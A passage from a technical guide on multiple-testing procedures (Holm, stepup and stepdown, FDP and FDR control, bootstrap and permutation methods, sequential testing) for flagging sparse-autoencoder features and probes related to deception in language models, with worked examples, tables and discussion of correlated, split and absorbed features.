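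The low first threshold matters more for a stepdown procedure than for other methods, because the p-values have to pass every threshold in turn. Suppose 500 features each have a p-value of 10⁻⁶ and all the others are unremarkable. Holm's procedure flags all 500, but the FDP procedure with the harmonic repair flags none, because the first p-value is above its first threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁷. It stops there even though its threshold at the 500th position is about 9×10⁻⁶, nine times the p-value of those features.

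## How does a stepup procedure differ, and does it find more?

A stepup procedure with the same critical values flags all 500 features in that example, because it starts with the largest p-value instead of the smallest. It compares p(s) with α_s, then p(s−1) with α_{s−1}, and so on, until it finds a p-value at or below its critical value. It then flags that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value. If it finds no such p-value, it flags nothing. In the example, it passes over the 32,268 unremarkable features and stops at the 500th smallest p-value, which is well below its critical value, so it never checks whether the smallest p-value meets its own, much lower critical value.

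With the same critical values, stepup always flags at least as many features as stepdown. If stepdown flags r features, then p(r) is at or below α_r, so a stepup procedure, which starts from the largest p-value, must stop at position r or earlier. In Hemerik's example with four p-values, stepdown flags one hypothesis and stepup flags three, because the third p-value meets its threshold. However, stepup with the same critical values does not in general guarantee control of the false discovery proportion, and without that guarantee the extra flags aren't worth having.

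### What the extra flags cost

For ten tests at α = 0.05, Holm's critical values are 0.005, 0.00556, 0.00625 and so on up to 0.05. If the two smallest p-values are 0.0052 and 0.0054 and the other eight are above 0.05, stepdown flags nothing, because 0.0052 is above 0.005. Stepup starts from the largest p-value and continues down to the second smallest, where 0.0054 is below 0.00556, so it flags two hypotheses.

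Holm's proof does not cover those two flags. A stepdown procedure makes a false flag only if at least one true null has a very small p-value. A stepup procedure can also make false flags when several true nulls have moderately small p-values at once. For example, suppose there are two tests, both nulls are true, and the critical values are 0.025 and 0.05. In 5% of scans, one p-value (each equally often) is below 0.025 and the other is above 0.05. In another 2.5%, both are between 0.025 and 0.05. Each p-value is valid, since it is below 0.025 in 2.5% of scans and below 0.05 in 5%. Stepdown makes a false flag only in the first group. Stepup also flags both hypotheses in the second group, so its FWER is 7.5%.

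Romano and Shaikh worked out how far the critical values must come down to prevent this. Let s₀ be the number of true nulls, and suppose a stepup procedure makes R flags, of which V are spurious and V is at least k. The other flags are false nulls, and only s − s₀ of those exist, so R is at most s − s₀ + V. Every spurious flag has a p-value at or below α_R. The V-th smallest p-value among the true nulls therefore satisfies

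q(V) ≤ α_{s−s₀+V}.

The k-FWER is thus at most the probability that q(j) ≤ α_{s−s₀+j} for at least one j from k to s₀, and the counting lemma bounds this probability under any dependence. If the critical values are α times some constants c_i, the bound is α times

s₀ × [c_{s−s₀+k}/k + Σ (c_{s−s₀+j} − c_{s−s₀+j−1})/j], summed from j = k + 1 to s₀.

As with the stepdown constant D, Romano and Shaikh take the largest value of this factor over all s₀ and divide all the critical values by it.

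With a smaller divisor, the error rate could exceed α. It is already exactly α at the worst s₀ when the false nulls all have p-values of zero and the true nulls have the joint distribution that attains the lemma's bound. Multiplying all the critical values by any constant above 1 would then raise it above α. Romano and Shaikh call this a weak form of optimality. It leaves open whether a team could raise some critical values while lowering others.

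For Lehmann and Romano's k-FWER values and 100 or more hypotheses, the divisor is 2.13 with k = 1, 2.16 with k = 2 and 2.17 with k = 3. The same formula gives about 2.2 for large k. Stepup therefore requires roughly halving every critical value, whatever k is. In the ten-test example the divisor is 2.11, which lowers the first two critical values to 0.00237 and 0.00263, and stepup then flags nothing either. The divisor depends far more on how the original values change with position than on k. A team that started from values proportional to position, iα/s, would have to divide them by 1,254 to control the FWER of 5,000 tests.

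In almost any realistic scan, dividing the critical values by roughly 2.2 cancels the advantage of stepup. If the corrected procedure flags r features, the r-th smallest p-value is at most kα/(s + k − r) divided by roughly 2.2. Unless r is more than about half of s, this bound is below kα/s, the lowest stepdown threshold, so stepdown also flags those r features. With 32,768 features, stepup could find more only by flagging over 17,000. For a team that wants to limit the number of spurious flags and knows nothing about the dependence, stepdown is the better choice.

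### Stepup control of the proportion

The comparison is closer for FDP control, where the critical values rise much faster along the list. If a stepup procedure makes R flags, the FDP exceeds γ only if at least ⌊γR⌋ + 1 of them are spurious. At least R − (s − s₀) must be spurious anyway, because only s − s₀ nulls are false. Let j be the larger of these two numbers. Then q(j) ≤ α_R whenever the FDP exceeds γ. Romano and Shaikh again apply the counting lemma to these events and take the largest factor over all s₀. The same weak optimality holds, so multiplying all the critical values by a constant greater than 1 would lose the guarantee of FDP control.

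The table gives the divisors for Lehmann and Romano's FDP values at γ = 0.1. The last row applies Romano and Shaikh's definitions to the running example.

| Hypotheses | Stepup | Stepdown | Stepdown, harmonic sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.37 | 2.04 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.89 | 3.42 | 5.20 |
| 5,000 | 6.14 | 4.62 | 6.79 |
| 32,768 | 7.69 | 6.14 | 8.67 |

In large scans, stepup flags at least as many features as stepdown with the harmonic sum, because it has a smaller divisor and a more lenient rule. Compared with stepdown using the sharper constant, stepup can find more or fewer. With 32,768 features, its critical values are 20% lower than that version's. If 100 features each had a p-value at 90% of the stepdown threshold for their position, and the rest were unremarkable, stepdown would flag all 100 and stepup none. But stepup flags all of the 500 features with p-values of 10⁻⁶, while stepdown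 misses them.

Which procedure is likely to find more depends on the smallest p-values. If a few features respond very strongly to the concept, stepdown gets past its first thresholds easily and benefits from the higher ones further along. Stepup is better when many features are related to the concept but none has an extreme p-value. Permutation tests can create this pattern artificially, because the number of arrangements limits how small their p-values can be. If 500 features all reach that minimum, stepup can flag them with about 100,000 arrangements, while stepdown needs about 4 million to flag anything.

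### When the correction is unnecessary

A team does not need to divide the critical values if the p-values of the true nulls satisfy Simes' inequality. The short proof by Guo and colleagues for the FDP uses only the fact that every spurious flag has a p-value at or below the last critical value, which holds for both stepup and stepdown. So under positive dependence among the true nulls, stepup with Lehmann and Romano's original values controls the FDP and never flags fewer features than stepdown.

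The other condition that lets a stepdown procedure use undivided values is that the true-null p-values remain valid given those of the false nulls. This condition is not enough for stepup. It holds automatically when every null is true, as in the example with two true nulls, but the error rate there was still 7.5%.

Guo and colleagues simulated 100 tests, 2,000 times per setting, to measure how much power a stepup procedure gains under positive dependence. The gain was quite noticeable when all the test statistics were strongly correlated. When tests were correlated only within blocks, larger blocks brought larger gains. Guo and colleagues also derived higher critical values for arbitrary dependence, which a team can use if it knows the joint distribution of each pair of true-null p-values.

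Hochberg's 1988 procedure applies the same idea to the FWER. It uses Holm's critical values in a stepup procedure without dividing them. Hochberg assumed independent p-values, and later authors extended the result to some forms of positive dependence. One is multivariate total positivity, a strong condition that holds, for example, for normally distributed statistics with a common non-negative correlation. Sarkar (2007), in *Stepup Procedures Controlling Generalized FWER and Generalized FDR*, describes a version for the k-FWER under this condition, with critical values that depend on the joint distribution of k null p-values at a time.

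In the ten-test example, Hochberg's procedure flags two hypotheses and Holm's flags none. In a large scan, the difference almost disappears. The 300th of 32,768 critical values is only 0.9% above the first, so Hochberg's procedure flags more than Holm's only if a p-value falls in that narrow gap.

### Procedures for the false discovery rate

The most widely used stepup procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, controls the FDR. It compares p(i) with iq/s, where q is the target rate. In the ten-test example with q = 0.05, the second critical value is 0.01, so Benjamini–Hochberg flags the same two hypotheses as Hochberg's procedure.

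Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to tests with positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). This condition concerns events that become easier to meet as the test statistics grow, such as "at least ten of them exceed 3". It requires that the probability of every such event never falls as the statistic of any one true null rises. Under PRDS, the FDR is at most qs₀/s. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics satisfy the condition if every true null has a non-negative correlation with every other test.

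Many feature scans use two-sided tests, which look for features that are more or less active on deceptive prompts. These tests can violate PRDS even when all the correlations are positive. Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its FDR target on two-sided tests even when the statistics are normal. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, showed this with a counterexample found by the model GPT-5.6 Pro, disproving a belief that statisticians had widely held for twenty years. In the counterexample, a shared random factor moves the statistics of the true nulls in one direction and those of the real effects in the other, and the FDR is above 0.0104 at q = 0.01. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at q = 0.05 the worst-case FDR is at least 1.26 times the target for two-sided tests and at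 least 1.62 times for one-sided tests.

These are worst cases. Weak correlation does little harm to the average FDP, but it makes the FDP vary much more from scan to scan. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 two-sided tests, a tenth of them with real effects, at a target of 0.1. The average FDP was about 0.09 both with independent tests and with a typical correlation of 0.1, but the standard deviation of the FDP rose from about 0.01 to about 0.05.

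To allow for arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s, which is 10.97 for 32,768 features. In the ten-test example the sum is 2.93, so the second critical value falls to 0.0034 and the procedure flags nothing. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) gives a procedure that is valid under PRDS and never rejects fewer hypotheses than Benjamini–Hochberg. On a standard dataset of 4,919 hypotheses, it raised the number of rejections from 1,340 to 1,412.

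### Direct control or a detour through the FDR

A team can also control the FDP indirectly, by Markov's inequality, if it runs the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure at q = γα. The critical values are then γαi/s divided by the harmonic sum.

Romano and Shaikh compared these with their own stepup values for the FDP. At γ = 0.1 and 5,000 hypotheses, the detour's critical values are 1.5 to 15 times smaller. The gap is widest at the two ends of the list and narrowest around the 75th position. Both stepup procedures give the same guarantee without assuming anything about dependence, so Romano and Shaikh's is always at least as good. They call the comparison somewhat unfair, because Benjamini and Yekutieli designed their procedure to control the FDR. For that goal, the Benjamini–Yekutieli values are larger.

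Romano and Shaikh also used both kinds of procedure to test which of 210 hedge funds had outperformed the risk-free rate. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure selected 16 funds with the FDR limited to 0.05, and the direct procedure selected 22 with the median of the FDP limited to 0.05. With both limits at 0.01, the counts were 0 and 20. The extra funds show how much the choice of guarantee can matter, but not that one procedure is better, because limiting the median of the FDP is a different guarantee from limiting its mean, the FDR.

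For normally distributed statistics there is now a cheaper detour. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that two-sided Benjamini–Hochberg at level q satisfies

P(FDP ≥ x) ≤ eq/x, with e ≈ 2.72,

for any number of tests and any correlations, as long as the statistics of the true nulls are jointly normal with known variances. For FDP control at (0.1, 0.05), a team can run Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.0018. With 32,768 features, its critical values are then about four times those of the Benjamini–Yekutieli detour.

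Wei's proof relies on a version of Simes' inequality in which the bound is eα instead of α. The proof by Guo and colleagues also works with this version, so for two-sided tests on jointly normal statistics, a team can divide the direct stepup values by 2.72 instead of 7.69. But differences between group averages are only approximately normal, and the approximation is least reliable for the very small p-values that determine the results of a large scan.

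The table below lists the procedures and their divisors for 32,768 features and γ = 0.1, where m = ⌊γi⌋ + 1. All the procedures require valid p-values.

| Procedure | Critical value at position i | Guarantee | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm (stepdown) | α/(s − i + 1) | FWER ≤ α | none |
| Hochberg (stepup) | α/(s − i + 1) | FWER ≤ α | independence or certain positive dependence |
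| k-FWER stepdown | kα/(s + k − i), or kα/s for i ≤ k | k-FWER ≤ α | none |
| k-FWER stepup | the same, divided by about 2.2 | k-FWER ≤ α | none |
| FDP stepdown | mα/(s + m − i) | P(FDP > γ) ≤ α | true nulls valid given the false ones, or Simes' inequality |
| FDP stepdown, corrected | the same, divided by 6.14 | P(FDP > γ) ≤ α | none |
| FDP stepup | mα/(s + m − i) | P(FDP > γ) ≤ α | positive dependence among true nulls |
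| FDP stepup, normal statistics | the same, divided by 2.72 | P(FDP > γ) ≤ α | true nulls jointly normal, two-sided tests |
| FDP stepup, corrected | the same, divided by 7.69 | P(FDP > γ) ≤ α | none |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (stepup) | iq/s | FDR ≤ q | independence or PRDS |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli (stepup) | iq/s, divided by 10.97 | FDR ≤ q | none |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli with Markov's inequality | γαi/s, divided by 10.97 | P(FDP > γ) ≤ α | none |

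## Do correlated features break the guarantee?

Correlated features do not break the guarantee of a procedure that allows for any dependence. Holm's procedure, the k-FWER stepdown procedure and the rescaled FDP procedures keep their error rates at or below α even if features are copies or opposites of one another.

The undivided FDP procedures and Benjamini–Hochberg do not have this protection. A team that wants to use the higher thresholds of these procedures must either argue that its features meet the conditions in the proofs or learn the dependence from its data.

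### Where the dependence comes from

A scan measures every feature on the same prompts. If the deceptive prompts happen to contain more dialogue, every feature that responds to dialogue shifts at once. For two unrelated features, the correlation between the test statistics is roughly the correlation between the activations across prompts, so features that fire together tend to get small p-values together. (This takes the prompts to be independent of one another, which is a separate assumption.)

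Some features overlap heavily. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the features of vision models in a tree and compared each with its siblings, the other features under the same parent. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. In one type of autoencoder, about 1,700 CLIP features and about 700 DINO features had an index above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

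Many published measurements of redundancy use the cosine between decoder directions, which is a poor guide to whether two p-values are correlated. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) constructs features with identical decoder directions that never fire together, and features with perpendicular directions that always fire in exact proportion. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that dead features, which never fire, often keep directions close to their random starting values and can pass for duplicates at a cosine threshold of 0.7. To assess dependence in a scan, a team should use correlations between activations, which it can compute from its own prompts.

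Dictionaries also divide concepts between features. In splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several more selective ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched a dictionary of 32,768 features and found that a model's refusal direction corresponds to a set of seven, including one each for hedging, bureaucratic language, apologies and the standard opening of a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some refusal features recur across settings and others are specific to a subcategory such as harassment.

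In absorption, a general feature does not fire where a more specific one does. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Training penalises active features, so the autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general one off for that word. The reconstruction stays perfect with one active feature instead of two. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 on a task of this kind, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. A general deception feature could therefore miss the lies that have their own specialised feature.

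A badly tuned dictionary can mix concepts as well. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders that allowed only 1.8 active features on toy models with an average of two concepts active at a time. Each learned feature then included parts of the concepts correlated with its own. In a scan, this could make a feature for an unrelated concept respond slightly to deception. Its null would be false, so flagging it would not count as an error, but its label would be misleading.

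Probes are likely to depend on one another even more strongly than features do. A thousand probes trained on the same activations and labels, at neighbouring layers and token positions, may be noisy versions of a few classifiers.

### Features that compete

Some of this dependence is negative. Features jointly account for the same activation, so when one accounts for more of it, less is left for the others. Absorption can also reverse the sign of a correlation. In the toy model of *A is for Absorption*, the general concept is present in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%. If the specific concept appears only with the general one, the correlation between the two concepts is about 0.40. After full absorption, the two learned features never fire together, and their correlation is about −0.11.

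The clearest negatively correlated pairs are among dense features, which fire on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that most features active on more than 30% of inputs in GPT-2 and Gemma have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that these sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative activations, so a quantity that is often positive and often negative needs one feature for each sign. If the quantity follows a standard normal distribution, the two features have a correlation of about −0.47.

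Competition alone has much less effect on sparse features. Two features that each fire on 1% of inputs, but never on the same input, have a correlation of only −0.01. A scan also compares whole prompts, and features that compete for a token can still fire on different tokens in the same prompt. Strong negative dependence is therefore probably confined to a small part of the dictionary, but the theorems require their conditions to hold without exception.

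### Which assumption could hold?

Features that share prompts and concepts are not independent. Benjamini–Hochberg relies on a weaker condition, PRDS, which requires that when a feature unrelated to the concept has a larger p-value, the other features are not more likely to have small ones. Two negatively correlated features violate this in one-sided tests. If the unrelated feature happens to be less active on deceptive prompts, its p-value is large, and the other feature is more likely to have a small one.

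The guarantee for the undivided FDP procedures holds if the true nulls are positively dependent, so a negative correlation between a real deception feature and a feature unrelated to deception doesn't break it. Two such unrelated features that are negatively correlated with each other do violate the condition, but this doesn't necessarily raise the error rate. For example, if their one-sided p-values always add up to 1, they can't both be small, so the two features are never falsely flagged together.

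Lehmann and Romano's condition that the true-null p-values stay valid given those of the real features is no easier to defend. Suppose the test statistics of an unrelated feature and a real one are normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the real feature scores two standard deviations above its own average. The unrelated feature's statistic then has a mean of 1 instead of 0, and its chance of a one-sided p-value of 0.001 or less is about 0.008, eight times what the condition allows. Any unrelated feature that fires in the same contexts as a deception feature has this problem.

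None of the three assumptions is therefore a safe default for learned features. They may be good approximations, but a team that wants to state an unqualified guarantee needs a procedure that does not rely on them.

### Spurious flags that arrive together

Even when a procedure's guarantee holds, dependence between features changes what a bad scan looks like. Suppose 8 of the 32,768 features are related to deception and always have p-values near zero. The other 32,760 are unrelated to deception and form 819 independent blocks of 40 near-copies, and the features in each block share a single p-value. The team runs Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1.

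A block joins the list of 8 if its p-value is at most 48 × 0.1/32,768, or about 0.00015. With 819 blocks, at least one joins in about 12% of scans, allowing for the rare scans in which several join at once. In those scans, the list has at least 48 flags, and at least 83% of them (40 of 48) are spurious. In the other 88% of scans, the list is perfect. The average FDP is almost exactly 10%, as the procedure guarantees, but no individual scan has an FDP near 10%.

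If the same 32,760 features were independent, the average would again be 10%, but about 60% of scans would contain spurious flags, usually only one or two. A team looking only at the average could not tell the two dictionaries apart.

The pattern can be more extreme with probes. Suppose a team tests 1,000 probes: 20 related to deception and 980 near-copies of one useless classifier. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 flags all 980 whenever their shared p-value is at most 0.1, so one scan in ten gives a list that is 98% false. The undivided stepup procedure for the FDP, at (0.1, 0.05), flags them in 5% of scans. This is within its guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee doesn't limit the proportion of false discoveries in those scans.

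A milder correlation spread over all the tests has a similar effect. In *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic*, Delattre and Roquain simulated Benjamini–Hochberg with 1,000 one-sided tests, 800 of them true nulls. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of tests, the distribution of the FDP was drastically skewed. Its 95th percentile was much higher than with independent tests, while its median was slightly lower. The procedure was too lenient for a team that wants 95% confidence that the FDP is below its limit, though stricter than necessary for controlling the median.

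In the dictionary with 819 blocks, the undivided stepdown procedure for the FDP exceeds its limit in only about 0.1% of scans, compared with the permitted 5%. This is because it counts the 32,760 unrelated features as separate chances of an error, when there are only 819. Holm's procedure starts at a threshold of 1.5×10⁻⁶, but a procedure that could detect the copies could start at 0.05/819, or 6.1×10⁻⁵, which is 40 times higher.

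### Learning the dependence by resampling

Romano and Wolf's *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* does this with the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing from the existing sample with replacement. These are the steps for a scan that controls the FWER at 0.05.

1. Compute a test statistic for each feature, such as the difference between the two groups of prompts divided by its standard error.
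2. Draw a new set of prompts with replacement from each group. Keep all the activations of a prompt together, so that features that fire together still do.
3. Recompute each feature's difference, subtract the original difference so that only noise remains, and standardise it. Record the largest value over all features.
4. Repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold, and every feature whose original statistic exceeds it gets a flag.
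5. Remove the flagged features, take the largest values again over the remaining ones, and apply the new, lower threshold. Stop when a round adds no flags.

Forty copies of a feature produce the same largest value as one copy, so duplicates do not raise the threshold. Every round uses the same resamples.

For the k-FWER, the procedure uses the k-th largest value instead of the largest, and it stops after the first round if that round yields fewer than k flags. In later rounds, up to k − 1 of the flags so far may be spurious, so the team has to put k − 1 flagged features back into the pool in every possible combination and use the highest resulting threshold. With k = 50 and a few hundred flags, there are far too many combinations to try. Romano and Wolf suggest a limit of about 50 combinations, which for k = 50 means choosing the 49 features to put back from only the 50 weakest flags. To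 control the FDP, the team runs the procedure for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, as described earlier.

Romano and Wolf compared this with Lehmann and Romano's undivided procedure in simulations. Each simulation ran 400 tests on a sample of 100 observations, and 100 of the tests had real effects. They set both procedures to control the FDP at (0.1, 0.05). The table gives the average number of real effects found and, in brackets, the share of simulations in which the FDP exceeded 0.1.

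| Correlation between tests | Lehmann and Romano | Bootstrap, FDP | Bootstrap, FWER (real effects found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 (1.5%) | 29.7 (1.7%) | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 (0.7%) | 34.0 (4.2%) | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 19.2 (0.7%) | 49.2 (4.5%) | 36.2 |

The bootstrap found about twice as many real effects as Lehmann and Romano's procedure, and its advantage was largest at the highest correlation. There, the bootstrap used most of its permitted error, while Lehmann and Romano's procedure used hardly any. Strong correlation also narrowed the gap between FDP and FWER control, because when errors occur in groups, it is hard to allow just a few.

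However, the guarantee is only asymptotic, holding as the number of prompts grows while the number of features stays fixed. A scan with 32,768 features and a few hundred prompts is far from that limit. Rare features are the main worry. If a feature fires on 3 prompts out of 1,000, about 5% of the resamples contain none of those 3 prompts. Suvorikova and colleagues resampled whole documents to compare dictionaries, a different task with the same weakness. Their 95% intervals covered the true values 94.5% to 95.5% of the time in a well-behaved simulation, but substantially less often when a few rare documents had a large influence.

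### Shuffling the labels

In a permutation version, the team shuffles the labels instead of resampling the prompts. The rest of the procedure is the same, including keeping each prompt's activations together and recording the largest statistic. Romano and Wolf note that their main theorem covers permutation tests, so this version controls the k-FWER with any number of prompts.

It also needs far fewer arrangements than the 655,000 or so that Holm's procedure requires. A thousand are enough, because the team only needs to estimate the 95th percentile of the largest statistic. The statistics should be on a comparable scale, since a few features with erratic values would otherwise set the threshold for all the others.

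The exact guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling must leave the joint distribution of all the unrelated features unchanged. This is a stronger condition than requiring each feature's null to be true. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of prompts in both groups, always together on honest prompts and never together on deceptive ones. Both nulls are true, but the shuffled data have a dependence between the features that neither group has. A null of equal means, as in Welch's test, is also too weak, because the activations can still vary more in one group.

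There is no general proof that permutation controls the FDP. Romano and Wolf point out that an earlier permutation method for the FDP had no guarantee, either in finite samples or asymptotically. Running k-FWER procedures one after another can fail even when the dependence is fully known, and Delattre and Roquain give two examples. With two independent tests, both nulls true and γ = 0.5, a stepup version lets the FDP exceed γ in 8.9% of scans at α = 0.05. With 30 tests, half of them true nulls, and a common correlation of 0.3, a stepdown version lets the FDP exceed its limit in slightly more than 5.1% of cases. The stepdown excess is too small to matter in practice, but it rules out a general proof that the stepdown version controls the FDP.

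### Using a known dependence

Guo and colleagues count pairs of features, rather than single features as in the basic argument for arbitrary dependence. If an average of one unrelated feature per scan has a p-value below some cut-off, then by Markov's inequality, ten or more do so in at most 1/10 of scans. Ten such features form 90 ordered pairs. If the features are independent, the average number of such pairs per scan is about 1, so ten or more features fall below the cut-off in at most about 1/90 of scans. If the features are near-copies of each other, the average number of pairs is much higher and the bound is useless.

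Their procedures use single features to bound small numbers of errors and pairs to bound larger ones, then set the critical values so that the total stays at α. In simulations of 50 tests with a slight or moderate common correlation, the procedures detected considerably more real effects than Romano and Shaikh's.

The method assumes that every pair of null p-values has the same, known joint distribution. That may be reasonable in a designed experiment where every treatment shares one control group. In a dictionary of features, the assumption is false because some pairs are near-copies, some are opposites and most are almost unrelated.

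Delattre and Roquain show how much such knowledge would be worth. For one-sided normal statistics with a common correlation ρ, they derive the stepup critical values

α_i = Φ̄(√ρ · Φ̄⁻¹(α) + √(1 − ρ) · Φ̄⁻¹(γi/s)),

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With ρ = 0 this is Benjamini–Hochberg at q = γ. With ρ = 0.1, the 100th threshold for 32,768 features at (0.1, 0.05) is about 8×10⁻⁵, roughly 30 times that of the stepdown procedure divided by D. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many tests, and only if ρ is right.

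For learned features, label permutation with FWER or k-FWER control seems the best of these options, provided the null is that the labels are jointly independent of the unrelated features. A team that needs proven FDP control has to use the rescaled procedures, which have lower thresholds.

### One discovery or forty?

The FDP is calculated over hypotheses. If a concept is split over 40 features and the team tests each one, it makes 40 discoveries, but a reader who thinks in concepts would count one. Suppose a list contains 40 features of one real deception concept and 4 unrelated features. The FDP is 4/44, or 9%, which is within a limit of 10% only because the duplicates of the real concept enlarge the denominator. Counted by concept, four of the five discoveries are false, or 80%.

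The FDP can also overstate the share of false concepts. In the dictionary with 819 blocks, a bad scan lists 8 real features and 40 copies of one unrelated feature. Its FDP is 83%, but if the 8 real features are separate concepts, only one of the nine concepts is false.

Researchers who evaluate dictionaries have run into the same problem. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one learned feature counted as two recoveries because it matched two true directions that were opposites. It fired on all the samples of one direction and none of the other. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that duplicate features can inflate the score for how consistently a method finds the same features in repeated training runs. It therefore also reports the share of features that are neither dead nor duplicates.

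A team could merge features into groups before testing, but it would need a rule for which features count as the same. Co-activation finds near-copies but misses cases where a broad feature splits into narrow ones. In an idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the narrow features share a decoder direction and divide the broad feature's cases between them. With 40 equal parts, each narrow feature has a co-activation score of only 0.16 with the broad feature and zero with the other narrow features. Grouping by decoder direction would work here, but it would also group dead features.

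In many real cases, two features overlap only partly. Suvorikova and colleagues matched the features of two dictionaries by activation and found a pair of features that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The match covered 99% of one feature's activation energy (its average squared activation) but only 55% of the other's.

A task-based criterion avoids some of this. In the standard test for splitting, as *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, researchers select the features that best detect a word's first letter, then add more. They count a split if an added feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. A team could similarly test whether a second deception feature detects lies that the first one misses. If it does, the two are worth reporting separately even if they belong to one concept.

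Whatever the grouping criterion, the team should form the groups on separate prompts, or at least without using the labels, and then test each group once. For near-copies, it can average the activations within each group, which reduces 32,760 tests to 819 in the example. Multiplying the smallest p-value in each group by 40 is also valid but gains nothing, because comparing the result with 0.05/819 is the same as comparing the original p-value with 0.05/32,760. Flagging a group supports only the claim that something in it is related to deception, not that every feature in it is.

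Guo and colleagues instead propose setting the FDP to zero whenever there are fewer than k spurious flags. With k = 41, a single spurious block of 40 no longer counts as a failure. This suits a team that expects errors to come in clumps and can tolerate one clump, but a list of 48 flags with 40 spurious ones would satisfy the guarantee. Testing groups is more informative if the team reports its findings as concepts, because a guarantee on features does not extend to concepts formed by merging the flags afterwards.

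## Can testing stop early when the data arrive one batch at a time?

The procedures so far assume that a team fixes its prompts in advance and tests each feature or group of features once. But deceptive transcripts often arrive in batches because people have to write and label them, and a team will want to look at the results after each batch. The team can do this and stop once the evidence is strong enough, but it can't use ordinary p-values.

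### Why repeated looks inflate the error

If the team tests an unrelated feature after each of five equal batches and flags it the first time its p-value is 0.05 or less, the chance of a false flag is 14.2%, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. That chance rises to 37.4% with 100 batches and 53.0% with 1,000. In a dictionary of 32,768 unrelated features, testing after each of five batches would produce about 4,650 false flags, compared with about 1,638 from a single test.

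The error rate for five looks is below 5 × 5% because each look reuses the earlier data. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) give 22.6% as the worst case, which occurs when the looks are nearly independent, as when each sample is far larger than the one before. The inflation is greater at stricter significance levels. Five equally spaced looks multiply the error rate by 2.8 at the 5% level and 3.3 at the 1% level, and the factor approaches five as the level falls. A large scan, with thresholds near one in a million, is therefore not far from the worst case.

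If the team plans five looks, it can multiply the smallest of a feature's five p-values by five and use the result in any of the earlier procedures. In a large scan, this only slightly raises the z-score a feature needs. For Holm's first threshold in a two-sided test, it rises from 4.81 to 5.12.

Other corrections account for the data that successive looks share. Pocock's correction uses the same level at every look. For two looks at an overall level of 0.05, that level is 0.0294, compared with 0.025 if the team halves the overall level. O'Brien and Fleming's correction is very strict at first and close to the ordinary level at the end. Alpha-spending functions let the team change the number and timing of its looks, but the guarantee is lost if the decision to look depends on the data, as when a team checks its p-values whenever a batch seems promising.

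### Sampling until a statistic reaches a boundary

Bartroff (2014), in *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data*, builds early stopping into the stepdown and stepup procedures. Each hypothesis has a stream of data, such as one feature's activations prompt by prompt, and a running test statistic that rises with evidence against the null. The procedures compare this statistic with upper boundaries B_1 ≥ B_2 ≥ … ≥ B_s and lower boundaries A_1 ≤ A_2 ≤ … ≤ A_s. The upper boundaries serve the same purpose as the critical values α_1 ≤ … ≤ α_s, while the lower boundaries limit the risk of missing real effects.

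Suppose the team has rejected r hypotheses and accepted c so far. When the team accepts a hypothesis, it leaves the feature unflagged and stops testing it. Each stage of the stepdown version has four steps.

1. Sample every undecided stream until at least one statistic rises to B_{r+1} or falls to A_{c+1}.
2. Compare the largest statistic with B_{r+1}, the next largest with B_{r+2}, and so on. Reject these hypotheses in order, and stop at the first statistic that falls short.
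3. Compare the smallest statistic with A_{c+1}, the next smallest with A_{c+2}, and so on, and accept in the same way.
4. Drop the decided streams, update r and c, and start the next stage with the relaxed boundaries. Finish when no streams are left.

Bartroff illustrates this with three streams of zeros and ones. Each 1 raises that stream's statistic by about 0.41, and each 0 lowers it by the same amount. The upper boundaries are 1.93, 1.53 and 0.86, and the lower ones are −2.34, −1.94 and −1.27. The table shows three simulated runs, with the final value of each statistic in brackets.

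| Run | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Stream 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject at observation 7 (2.03) | reject at 7 (2.03) | accept at 10 (−2.43) |
| 2 | reject at 7 (2.03) | reject at 8 (1.62) | accept at 8 (−2.43) |
| 3 | reject at 7 (2.03) | reject at 7 (2.03) | reject at 7 (1.22) |

In the second run, stream 2 never reaches 1.93, but the procedure rejects its hypothesis at 1.62 because one rejection has already lowered the boundary to 1.53. In the third run, two rejections lower the boundary to 0.86, which stream 3 has already passed.

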